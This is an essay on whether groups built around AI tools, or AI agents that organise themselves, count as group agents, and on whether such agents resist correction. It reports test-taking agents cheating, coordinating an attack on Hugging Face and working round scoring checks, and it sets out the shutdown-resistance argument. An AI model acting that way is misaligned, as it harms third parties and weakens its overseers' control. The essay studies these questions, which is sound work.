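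An explanation of which molecules the chemists picked has to mention what the group was looking for, because the same chemists with the same wishes would have picked different molecules under a different criterion. Moen could object that the chemists' own wishes explain everything, since they follow the criterion only to keep their jobs, but those wishes alone don't explain why they picked these molecules and not others. This is true even if a fictionalist adds that the criterion exists only on paper and in the chemists' heads.

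The group can still contradict itself. Suppose that in March it rules out every molecule with a certain ring of atoms because two of them damaged liver cells, and in June it chooses a molecule with that ring as its most promising candidate. The program now has to work from a record that contains both decisions. The group therefore adds a procedure for comparing new decisions with old ones and voting on which to give up, much like Pettit's straw votes. List's three conditions don't mention such a procedure, but it supplies the rational unity that Pettit requires, and without it there may be no answer to what the group thinks about the ring. Evidence of this unity would be that someone notices the contradiction and later choices follow the corrected judgment. Always keeping the latest decision would also make the record consistent, but the group would then discard a sound warning as readily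 as a mistaken one.

So far the foundation has decided each time whether to test what the chemists recommend. If it gives them a budget and lets them order tests, hire laboratories and license the drug, the group can act on its own conclusions, which is the third condition. One could check whether the group has this authority by seeing if it looks for another laboratory when its usual one closes, or tells the foundation and waits, as advisers would. If the foundation reconsiders every recommendation from scratch, it is the better candidate for the agent.

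The group now has a good claim to be an agent, though the program has not changed. It still has no goal and does nothing until someone asks it to.

### How much of the choosing the program does

The chemists are unlikely to read 10,000 proposals, so suppose the program ranks them by predicted performance and shows the chemists only the top ten. One can measure each side's contribution in *bits*, where each bit halves the number of options, so cutting N options to one takes log₂ N bits.

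| Who selects | Options before | Options after | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 10,000 | 10 | log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.0 |
| Chemists | 10 | 1 | log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 |
| Both together | 10,000 | 1 | log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 |

Measured in bits, the program does three quarters of the selecting. This gives it influence over the result, because the chemists will never see the molecule in eleventh place. But it doesn't show that the program has a goal, since a broken freezer that ruined all but ten of 10,000 samples would also supply 10 bits of selection.

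To find out whether the program has a goal, one would have to change what its ranking achieves, as with the mouse and the cheese. The foundation could start developing whichever molecule came tenth on the list and give the program time to learn this. If the program's goal were to get a particular molecule developed, it would start ranking that molecule tenth, but if it only predicts which molecules will work, its ranking would stay the same.

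The shares also depend on what the chemists are free to do. If they reject nine lists of ten and choose from the next, they have picked one of the program's top hundred, and each side has supplied 6.6 bits. The shares depend, too, on the set of molecules one starts from. A common estimate is that about 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules are possible. Choosing one of those takes about 199 bits, so the chemists' 3.3 bits are less than 2 per cent of the total. But the chemists also chose the protein and wrote the criterion, which the calculation leaves out. Some bits also matter more than others. If nine of the ten molecules on the list are poisonous, the last 3.3 bits matter most to patients.

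How the developers train the program affects what kind of influence it has. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that training an AI adviser to produce good results favours manipulation, because the results depend on whether the client takes the advice, while training it to predict what would follow from each option does not. If the developers retrain the drug program on how often the chemists accepted its molecules, rather than on how the molecules performed in tests, they may end up with a program that is good at pleasing chemists. Drexler expects that competition may sometimes favour such systems anyway.

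### Where the group's flexibility comes from

Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a group whose parts all have fixed policies is at most a trivial agent. They don't apply this to people choosing among a tool's outputs. But if the program answers requests by an unchanging rule, with the record as one of its inputs, and the group still changes its policy when circumstances change, it seems to follow that the change must come from the people or from somebody retraining the program.

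For example, hospitals might report that most patients with the resistant strain also take drugs for HIV. Given the same protein and the same record, the program will propose the same molecules. If the group starts to avoid molecules that interact with HIV drugs, either the chemists have changed how they choose or someone has changed the program. An investigator could find out which by keeping one part fixed. If the group still adapts when the chemists apply last year's rule, the change to the program is responsible.

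A group agent of this kind also needs choosers who are replaceable but still use their judgment, and a standing criterion that allows both is hard to write. The easiest way to make the chemists replaceable is to turn the criterion into a checklist, such as "take the most potent molecule that costs less than a dollar a day". Anyone could apply that, including a second program. But people who only apply a checklist follow a fixed policy too, so no part of the group would adapt. Like the branch office with its rulebook, the group could be an agent only together with whoever rewrites the list. A criterion that states an aim, such as curing patients who can't afford the present treatment, makes newcomers harder to train but leaves them room to adapt.

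### Choosing without a common aim

Picbreeder, a website that the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley and his colleagues launched in the late 2000s, had a tool, human selectors and a shared record, but it was not an agent. Visitors saw about fifteen images, each drawn by a small neural network, and clicked on the ones they liked. The software then produced altered versions of those images for the next round. Visitors could publish their results, and anyone could continue breeding from a published image.

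Here people did all the selecting, because the software varied the images without ranking them. Picking one image out of fifteen supplies 3.9 bits of information, so someone who did it for twenty rounds supplied 78. Together, the visitors bred recognisable butterflies, skulls and cars, but they hadn't agreed on what the collection should become, and the site's rules didn't specify it. If visitors with different tastes had replaced them, the images would have changed, and nothing would have changed them back. A large share of the selecting done by people is therefore no better evidence of a group agent than a large share done by the tool.

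The lack of a common aim may even have helped. Stanley bred a car from another visitor's picture of an alien face after noticing that the eyes were starting to look like wheels. Someone trying to breed a car would probably not have started with a face. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley took images from the site as targets and had a similar algorithm favour whatever most resembled them. It usually failed to recreate the more complex ones, because the images that lead to a skull or a butterfly often look nothing like one. An organised group agent may therefore be worse than a crowd at some kinds of discovery. The chemists' criterion keeps the group working towards its aim, but it also leads them to drop a molecule that has no effect on tuberculosis and might have led to a treatment for something else.

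### Drexler's services and Ngo's reply

Drexler has a broader reason for thinking that tools need not add up to an agent. He expects very capable AI to consist of many *services*, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. People could combine them to do nearly anything, including improving AI, without building a single system that pursues its own long-term goals. He gives several arguments against treating such a collection as one agent:

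- There is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one, and rational agents who interact can end up with a result that all of them would gladly change.
- Services can work against each other to the client's benefit. The chemists could use one program to propose molecules and a rival program to find fault with them.
- A fixed function, such as a translation program, can't negotiate or adjust its behaviour to suit another system's purposes.
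- A client can consult one service and not its competitor, which wouldn't be possible if they were a single entity.

The last argument is weak, because a customer can call a bank's complaints department without calling its lawyers, and the bank may still be one agent. The others are good reasons to doubt that tools will merge by themselves. But the drug group's tools didn't have to merge or negotiate for it to become an agent. It became one because people gave it a record, a criterion, a way to correct itself and a budget. Drexler allows that people could combine services into agents of any complexity, and he calls the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "a real concern". He expects researchers to encounter many smaller mishaps first and learn from them.

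The AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that services will probably replace people in many jobs before any single system can do everything. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are also hard to divide. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how to split that work between a service for understanding and a service for writing essays. If Drexler lets the parts divide the work in ways that nobody specified or understands, Ngo points out, then each lobe of a human brain could also be called a service, even though a brain is as dangerous as any other agent.

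Ngo also describes two ways a set of services could become something close to an agent. In the first, people stop being involved. When a chief executive can no longer improve on one system's strategic advice or another's execution, the company has no reason to keep paying the executive, and it may give the remaining system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. In the second, developers train an overseer to combine services for whatever task comes up. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, and if it had goals, it could use the services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about how well such an overseer could compete.

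What happened to the chief executive could easily happen to the drug group. If the chemists accept the top-ranked molecule 98 times out of 100, someone will suggest cancelling the meeting, even though the two disagreements may have been the decisions that mattered. The effect on the group's agency depends on what replaces the meeting. If a fixed rule takes the top molecule every time, the group loses the people who noticed the hospitals' report about HIV drugs, and it becomes less of an agent. If a system that revises its own plans takes over, the group may remain an agent, but with fewer people able to redirect it.

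### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

The meeting may disappear without anyone planning to exclude people. If one group cancels its meetings and finishes a month sooner, its rivals may have to do the same or lose their funding. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls processes like this *robust agent-agnostic processes*. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but they all still arrive.

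Critch's serious example is an economy in which companies automate until people lose control of it. In one version, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies. Competition leads to much the same outcome each time, because slower producers lose business to faster ones, whoever they are.

Critch declines to call these processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to use the word anyway, he informally defines such an agent as a process whose boundary cuts across those of the agents it runs on, and which tends to keep going if someone interferes with one of them. This definition is too broad here because it seems to include the walk to the restaurant, which is only a shared action.

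Competition is a harder case than rush-hour traffic. It continues when the firms change, and it often leads to the same result by another route when one is blocked, so it looks robust in both of Pettit's senses. But a river can also reach the sea by another route after a landslide, without representing the sea. Firms track their own prices and rivals, but nothing in Critch's story tracks how automated the economy is and acts to make it more so. The drug group differs from such a process because its record and criterion guide what it does; surviving a complete change of staff would not be enough to make it an agent.

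Critch's idea is still useful to anyone who wants to keep people in the group. He observes that the easiest way to stop one walker from going to the restaurant may be to persuade everybody to go elsewhere. Similarly, a rule requiring every drug developer to have human review may last longer than one laboratory's decision to keep its meetings.

### Building an agent around a tool without goals

Competition has favoured agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents by 2025, as Ngo's argument would suggest. Bengio and colleagues think this is dangerous and propose a non-agentic alternative called *Scientist AI*. It would have two parts, one that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability that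 a given answer to a question is true. The system would keep nothing from one question to the next.

They say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Having a goal involves an arbitrary preference for some outcomes over others, so the system needs a lasting internal state that tracks the preference. A program that classifies things as accurately as it can has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers give one class twice the weight of another. By this standard, a program that predicts which drug molecules will work has no goal unless its owners tilt its ranking towards molecules they have patented.

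Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next and having other software carry out the answers. Feeding new observations back in could also make the system aware of its situation. The drug group does something very similar. Its record and criterion supply the lasting state that the program lacks, and its budget supplies the means to act. Bengio and colleagues also want scientists to use their system to design experiments, and a laboratory that runs those experiments and reports the results back to the system already does most of what this conversion requires. A group could therefore be unsafe even if the tool it uses is safe.

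Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the system should estimate how likely each question or answer is to cause harm, and block it if the probability is above a threshold. This should catch a request for a nerve agent. It could miss a group agent that works through a thousand harmless requests, unless the check also covers the group's record, its aims and what it does with the answers. They accept that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

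Even a tool that only answers questions can affect the world through the people who believe it. Suppose the program predicts that molecule A will succeed, so the foundation spends more on A, and A succeeds because of the extra money. If the same is true of molecule B, either prediction would come true, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the program makes. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system's answers have no effect. The chemists could ask how each molecule would do if all the molecules got the same budget.

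### Whether the program is part of the group's mind

If the drug group is an agent, the program might be one of its parts or just a piece of equipment, like a microscope. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that a company's algorithms can be part of its mind. Courts usually decide what a company knew or intended from what its employees knew or intended. When software decides who gets a loan or which shares to buy, there may be no employee with the relevant knowledge or intention, so the company can escape liability for something that would have been an offence if a person had done it.

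Diamantis draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagine a man called Otto with a failing memory. Otto writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on their memories. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook's contents are among his beliefs. Diamantis thinks the law should likewise sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

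Suppose the drug group's record contains results showing that its best molecule damages the heart, and no chemist has read them. On Diamantis's approach, the group may know about the danger even though none of its members does. It would be unfair to apply this to every file a company has stored, because a company may never have used most of its data, whereas Otto relies on his notebook. A sensible limit would be to count only information that guides what the group does. If the program had already moved similar molecules down the ranking because of the heart results, the group was using the information, and it would be odd for it to claim it didn't know.

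Counting the program as part of the group's mind doesn't give the program a mind of its own, just as neither part of the actor-critic system aimed at the reward the whole pursued. Counting it this way also shouldn't excuse the people involved. List holds individuals responsible for what a group agent does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that did it. In the drug group, that could include the chemists, the foundation and whoever wrote the group's rules. But their shares of the blame may add up to less than one person would deserve for the same harm, which List calls a responsibility gap. He cites Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List's remedy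 is to hold the company itself responsible as well.

Diamantis's approach is more awkward to apply when the software is rented. If fifty rival groups use the same drug program, it would have to be part of fifty minds. That is possible, but the program seems more like a public library they all consult. The record and the criterion are better candidates for parts of the group, because they belong to it alone and the group would pursue something different without them.

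## Whether a group agent can form without being planned

The drug group became a candidate for agency because people deliberately gave it a record, a criterion and a budget. Most theories of group agency expect deliberate organisation of this kind. French requires an internal decision structure, Gilbert requires a joint commitment, and Pettit's straw votes are a procedure members knowingly follow. But in their 2011 book, List and Pettit allow that a group agent could in principle be organised without any joint intention among its members.

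In 2023 Pettit added the requirement that members intentionally go along with the guidance of a spokesperson or a constructed voice. That would exclude a network of couriers who each carry parcels for pay without knowing that the network exists, but it wouldn't exclude every unplanned group. Suppose several farmers start sharing a lorry to take vegetables to market. One gets into the habit of keeping the accounts and another of settling quarrels, and newcomers pick up these customs. After twenty years there may be a cooperative that would respond predictably to a new road or a bad harvest. Nobody founded it, but its members all knowingly go along with its customs.

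Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group forms. On Pettit's theory, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But that undertaking looks like something only an agent could do, so the group would have to exist before it could create itself. The farmers suggest a way out, because each step was taken by one farmer alone or by a few together, like the bathers who rescued the child. But the farmers are invented, and it would be better to watch a real group form and have a record of every message, which is possible when the members are AI systems.

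### Conventions that nobody proposed

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) experimented with populations of language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Their standard population had 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly picked two copies at random and prompted each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its own last five games. The instructions didn't mention a population, and there was no reward for population-wide agreement.

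Populations of all four models nevertheless settled on a single letter, and three of the models did so by the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 also agreed, as did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

In two of the models, copies showed no significant preference among the ten letters on their first turn, but their populations still settled on some letters more often than others. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in a simpler game with only the letters M and Q. After a match, a copy nearly always kept its letter (99.4 per cent of the time), and after a failure it nearly always switched (97.3 per cent). A bias appeared by the third turn. Copies with one history of two failures chose M 84.8 per cent of the time, but copies with the same history and the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Testing each copy on its own at the start would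 not have revealed this bias.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models would behave the same way if they had learned about this well-known game from their training data. The experimenters answer in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that copies can converge only by adapting to the letters they meet during play. That is a good reply about how a population arrives at one letter rather than another, but it leaves open whether the models had learned from human writing that players in such games ought to converge.

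A population with a convention is still far from being an agent. Ashery and colleagues added copies that always chose a different letter, and once there were enough of them, the whole population switched. With fewer, the other copies mostly kept to the old letter, but only because it had usually worked for them. Nothing in the population represented the convention as under threat or acted to restore it.

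### Measuring whether a group is more than its parts

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of models a common task. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies couldn't communicate and didn't know how many of them there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth across the target, so they had to find different roles.

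One of Riedl's measures asks whether the group's present error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

Here V is the group's error, X₁ to X₁₀ are the members' guesses, and I(A; B) is the *mutual information* between A and B, the number of bits one learns about B by knowing A. A positive score indicates *synergy*, information that the members' guesses provide only when taken together.

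For example, suppose two players each write 0 or 1 every round, apparently at random, but in half the games the sum is always odd and in the other half it is always even. Knowing one player's number doesn't help predict whether the next sum will be odd, but knowing the current sum is enough to predict it with certainty, so S is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit. Now suppose both players write the same number as each other and keep it for the whole game. Either player's number is then enough to predict every later round, so S is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 bit. A well-drilled group whose members all know the plan could therefore score lower than a disorganized one.

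Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions.

| Instructions to each member | Is S above zero? | Do three members' guesses together help to predict the group's next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Yes | No |
| Rules and an invented personality | Yes | No |
| Rules, a personality and advice to think about what the others might do | Yes, but the evidence is weaker | Yes |

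The score was positive even in groups that showed little sign of coordinating, so a positive score alone can't identify a group agent. Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups individually passed the usual test of statistical significance, no more than chance would produce, so the finding depends on pooling the results. The groups that received the advice developed more stable and distinct roles, and Riedl describes them as integrated, goal-directed units. But these groups didn't find the target significantly more often than the other groups did.

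*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition (2026)* presents Riedl's work as a way to check the common claim that a team of AI systems is more than the sum of its parts. Whether the team is an agent is a separate question. Jørgensen and colleagues note that studies measuring emergence don't supply a criterion for collective agency, and Riedl notes that similar structure appears in processes as simple as the spread of a contagion. Riedl also gave every member of the groups the same goal, so the groups were only partly unplanned.

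### The agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026 a much larger group organised itself, although its members were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a language model taking its own test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what some of them did. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

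Some of the tests were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tests tended to look for ways to cheat. Several found that they could leave one another notes in a shared software service. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the tests.

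The agents quickly developed roles. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a successor with more working time left. The successor sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Conventions also spread among the agents. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. Five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others copied it.

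Agents also claimed ownership of shared files and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. When the owner of one file stopped responding, a teammate checked what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. METR found that agents followed these conventions sensibly in many cases, but not always. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

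Some agents tried to help the rest by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own chances but might reveal something about the scoring. One promised to take part, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. When another agent reminded it of its promise, it decided to go ahead, though METR couldn't confirm that it did. Many volunteers had little working time left or believed they would fail anyway, so they were giving up less than it might seem. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew minutes before finishing, because the experiment might have spoiled its own result.

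At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request private data, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it. METR found that moral concerns like these rarely changed what agents did. A few agents considered alerting a human, but METR found none that tried.

This account calls for some caution. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for people to read, so they relied heavily on an AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. Copies of the same system made up about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors in the analysis and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Nearly a tenth of the agents' activity on the board was also missing from the data. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training,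 although one researcher said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Nobody planned this organisation, but the agents' readiness to organise may have come partly from that training.

### More than a crowd, less than a corporation

Alexei Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, distinguishes the message board, which was only a place to leave text, from "the Board", the social order that grew around it. Nobody set out to create the Board, it outlasted individual agents, and it had distinct roles. Its members also treated its demands as reasons to act. The agents produced rules together and then encountered them as constraints that seemed to come from outside, a process Grinbaum calls *self-transcendence*. He concludes that the Board was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

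He also warns that people turn such events into stories with a main character. He found no message in which the agents founded a collective, but within days journalists wrote about a swarm and a "hierarchical quasi-government". Grinbaum compares this with an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon, which gives their group a definite beginning. The warning also applies to philosophers, since anyone who writes that the Board wanted to cheat has already assumed that it had a goal.

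Grinbaum himself compares the Board's independence from its members to that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them. Queues and markets aren't group agents, so the Board's independence doesn't show that it had representations and goals and acted on them.

The group did well on representations. Agents' messages recorded what they had tried, and other agents relied on these records and sometimes corrected them. After some agents reported counterexamples, for example, the group abandoned an early theory about why their computers kept restarting. The agents also shared a false belief that the scoring system would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they put enormous effort into getting round a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

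It is harder to say whether the Board had a goal. Projects survived changes of membership, but about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one model and had similar tests to pass. This is like replacing the chemists with others who are just as keen to cure tuberculosis. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. These included all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply, but the attack had produced little of use by then, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so we can't tell whether the aim depended on those coordinators. A better experiment would have been to add agents whose tests were solvable and see whether they took up the search for a way to cheat.

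An individualist can explain most of what happened without referring to the Board. METR's analysis system examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the collective. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't check the classifications in detail. Still, a wish to pass the test and a general willingness to help would explain why so many joined, though they explain less well why an agent with second thoughts kept its promise. Explaining that requires mentioning what the others were counting on, but Moen could reply that this mattered only because the agent cared about it.

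The strongest reason to doubt that the Board was an agent is that it had no unified way of deciding. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after reading about a breakthrough, without a vote or an order from anyone with authority over them all. Any agent could issue a veto, and the others could ignore it. If two coordinators had given conflicting orders, there would have been no fact about which order the Board had adopted. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but a signature proved only which agent had written a message. No agent could speak for the Board, so it lacked the single voice that Pettit requires a group's members to go along with.

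Some of the small teams came closer. The team whose file lost its owner had a common plan, a rule about who could change the file, and a precedent for what to do when the rule failed. It dealt with an unexpected problem by extending its own practice, and its members knowingly went along with the result. If it had kept working this way with new members who had different tasks, it would have had a good claim to be an unplanned group agent. But it lasted a few days at most, and its members all wanted much the same thing.

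## Whether group agents resist correction, and what corrects them

If a company or a team of AI agents has a goal of its own, it might keep pursuing that goal after the people responsible for it want it to stop. Correction means an attempt by someone with authority over a system to change its goals, stop it or dismantle it. Organisations often survive such attempts, but many do so for reasons unrelated to being agents.

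### Three reasons why an organisation carries on

Suppose a government decides to close an agency that inspects steam boilers, because few boilers remain. Two years later the agency is still operating. The cause may be inertia, if the inspectors still get a list of addresses every Monday and nobody has told them to stop. The staff may be delaying the closure to protect their salaries. Or the agency itself may be resisting, if its goal is to prevent explosions, it has concluded through its usual procedures that closing would lead to more of them, and the staff act on that conclusion even if some would be glad to leave.

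The sociologist David Sills describes the first two causes in *Voluntary Associations*. Members often come to treat an organisation's procedures as ends in themselves, so its work centres on following them. Active members also want to keep their positions. Trade union leaders, for example, are reluctant to give up their status and income and return to the shop floor. Robert Michels concluded in 1911 that a minority ends up in control of every organisation. Sills cites Reinhard Bendix's objection that a ruling minority can impose its own idea of success only while the other members disagree about what success is or how to achieve it.

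To test whether the agency itself is resisting, one could replace its staff and guarantee everyone an equally good post elsewhere. Replacing the staff alone isn't enough, because a new union leader, for example, gets the same salary as the old one and so has the same reason to keep the job. To rule out inertia, one could also block the usual routine and see whether the agency finds another way to carry on. If it does so with staff who have nothing to lose, but gives up once someone shows that another body would prevent more explosions, then its goal is probably what keeps it going.

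### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, explain why an AI system might resist correction even if it does not fear death. Whatever its goal, it will usually expect to achieve more of it by continuing to run. It also has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because a future version with a different goal would serve the current one badly. This is true even if the system understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

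In their model, the system first chooses between acting normally and doing something that makes a shutdown less likely, at some cost. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone. Let v be the value that the system expects if it acts normally and continues, and c the value it places on shutting down. Let p be the probability of a shutdown if it acts normally, p′ the lower probability if it resists, and k the cost of resisting, which it bears only if it continues. Resisting is worthwhile if

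(p − p′) × (v − c) > (1 − p′) × k

The left side is what the system gains from the lower risk, and the right side is the expected cost.

The same calculation could apply to a company. Suppose it values staying in business at 100 and closing at 20. Regulators will close it with probability 0.5, or 0.2 if it lobbies them at a cost of 10. Lobbying has an expected gain of 0.3 × 80 = 24 and an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the company lobbies. If it valued closing at 90, the expected gain would be only 0.3 × 10 = 3, and it would do better to accept the risk of closure.

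Soares and colleagues prove that if c is low enough, the system always does better by resisting, and that if c is too high, it has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to make the programmers press the button. One could try to set c so that the system does equally well either way, but in 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements. They wanted a system that tolerates being switched off, doesn't deceive its programmers, reports or repairs broken safety measures, and builds only successors that people can also correct. For a company, the last requirement would rule out moving a dangerous business into a subsidiary that the regulator can't reach.

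The argument applies to most goals, but not all. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, considers a system whose final goal is to shut down. Such a system would press its own off switch if it could reach it.

### What has to be true of a group

For the argument to apply to a group, at least five things must be true:

1. The group has a goal that guides its choices whoever its members are.
2. The goal is unfinished, and the group judges that stopping would serve it worse than continuing.
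3. The group represents the threat of correction, for example in a report that its managers use.
4. It can do something about the threat, and its procedures allow it to consider doing so.
5. Its members will carry out what it decides.

Groups with a limited purpose may fail the second condition. Sills cites the Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which opposed British rule in the American colonies and dissolved once they had achieved their purpose. Other groups fail the fourth condition. Soares and colleagues point out that a simple machine is easy to stop with a button, and that trouble begins only when a system can consider disabling the button or manipulating whoever might press it. A committee whose rules let it discuss only the upkeep of a village hall can't plan against its own abolition, although its members can complain as individuals.

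The fifth condition matters much more for groups of people than for machines, because employees can refuse. Parts of a group also often have the power to correct it. A company's shareholders can wind it up, for example, and its board can dismiss the chief executive. If everyone accepts the shareholders' vote, the company itself has decided to close, so it isn't resisting correction. If the managers fight the vote, one part of the company is resisting another, and it may be unclear which part is acting for the whole company.

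### A charity that outlived its disease

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio and put his friend Basil O'Connor in charge. It had 3,100 local chapters and was funded by small donations from tens of millions of Americans. Sills studied it in *The Volunteers* (1957). According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the book raised questions about the foundation's devoted volunteers that are still relevant, including what would happen to their energy when they had done their job.

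O'Connor had been considering this for years, as Baghdady and Maddock (2008) describe in *Marching to a Different Mission*, drawing on the foundation's archives. When Jonas Salk began work on a vaccine in 1951, O'Connor said he felt like the head of General Motors with a car that was about to become obsolete. He recruited a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to think about the foundation's future. Glasser commissioned surveys of the public and the volunteers, and drew up 28 criteria for a new mission, including that it should suit a charity with many small donors. After the vaccine proved effective in 1955, O'Connor argued that closing an organisation with so much experience and popularity would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

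The leaders then looked for a problem to suit the organisation. They rejected old age partly because O'Connor thought it wouldn't interest the chapters, and mental illness partly because volunteers would have too little to do. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would add arthritis, birth defects and other conditions to its work on polio.

This is poor evidence for the argument about goals, even though it looks like an organisation resisting its own end. Nobody with authority over the foundation was trying to close it. Soares and colleagues would also expect an agent to keep its goal and treat its own survival as a means to it, whereas the foundation kept itself going and changed its goal. An agent that wanted only to end polio would have had no reason to take up arthritis. A realist could say that the foundation's goal had always been broader, since it had long paid for general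 research on viruses. That is possible, but almost any change of direction can be made to fit a broad enough goal after the fact.

The leaders' attachment to what they had built explains the decision better. O'Connor ran the foundation for more than thirty years, so nobody can tell whether a different leader would have closed it. According to its own history, the foundation, now called the March of Dimes, added premature birth to its mission in 2005, long after his death. But nobody was trying to close it then either, and its new leaders had their own positions to keep.

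In the chapters, inertia seems to have mattered more. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, and they owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor stopped paying for patients' care in 1960, and headquarters merged chapters to save money. Many chapters still thought of themselves as part of the Polio Foundation. They resisted the mergers, and more volunteers left than expected. Donors also associated the foundation with polio, and their contributions fell for ten years. Contributions began to rise again only in 1965, after the foundation had dropped its work on arthritis to concentrate on birth defects.

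The leaders of O'Connor's foundation could change its mission because headquarters led the chapters. In the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, the members had more power. When its national officers agreed to merge with O'Connor's foundation, its chapters voted to stay separate. The chapters cited differences in structure and methods, but loyalty to their own organisation would have led to the same vote.

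Sills mentions a clearer case of an organisation that outlived its purpose. The Townsend movement campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression. When prosperity returned and private pensions spread, its membership fell sharply. It turned to recreation for the elderly and kept going partly by selling goods.

### A board that couldn't remove its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that AI benefits humanity. In 2019 it added a company that could take money from investors, but the non-profit's board kept control of both. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

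Four days later OpenAI's board agreed to take Altman back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him eventually left, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), a Chinese magazine's account of a book on the company. The board had the formal power to choose a chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for the one it chose. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

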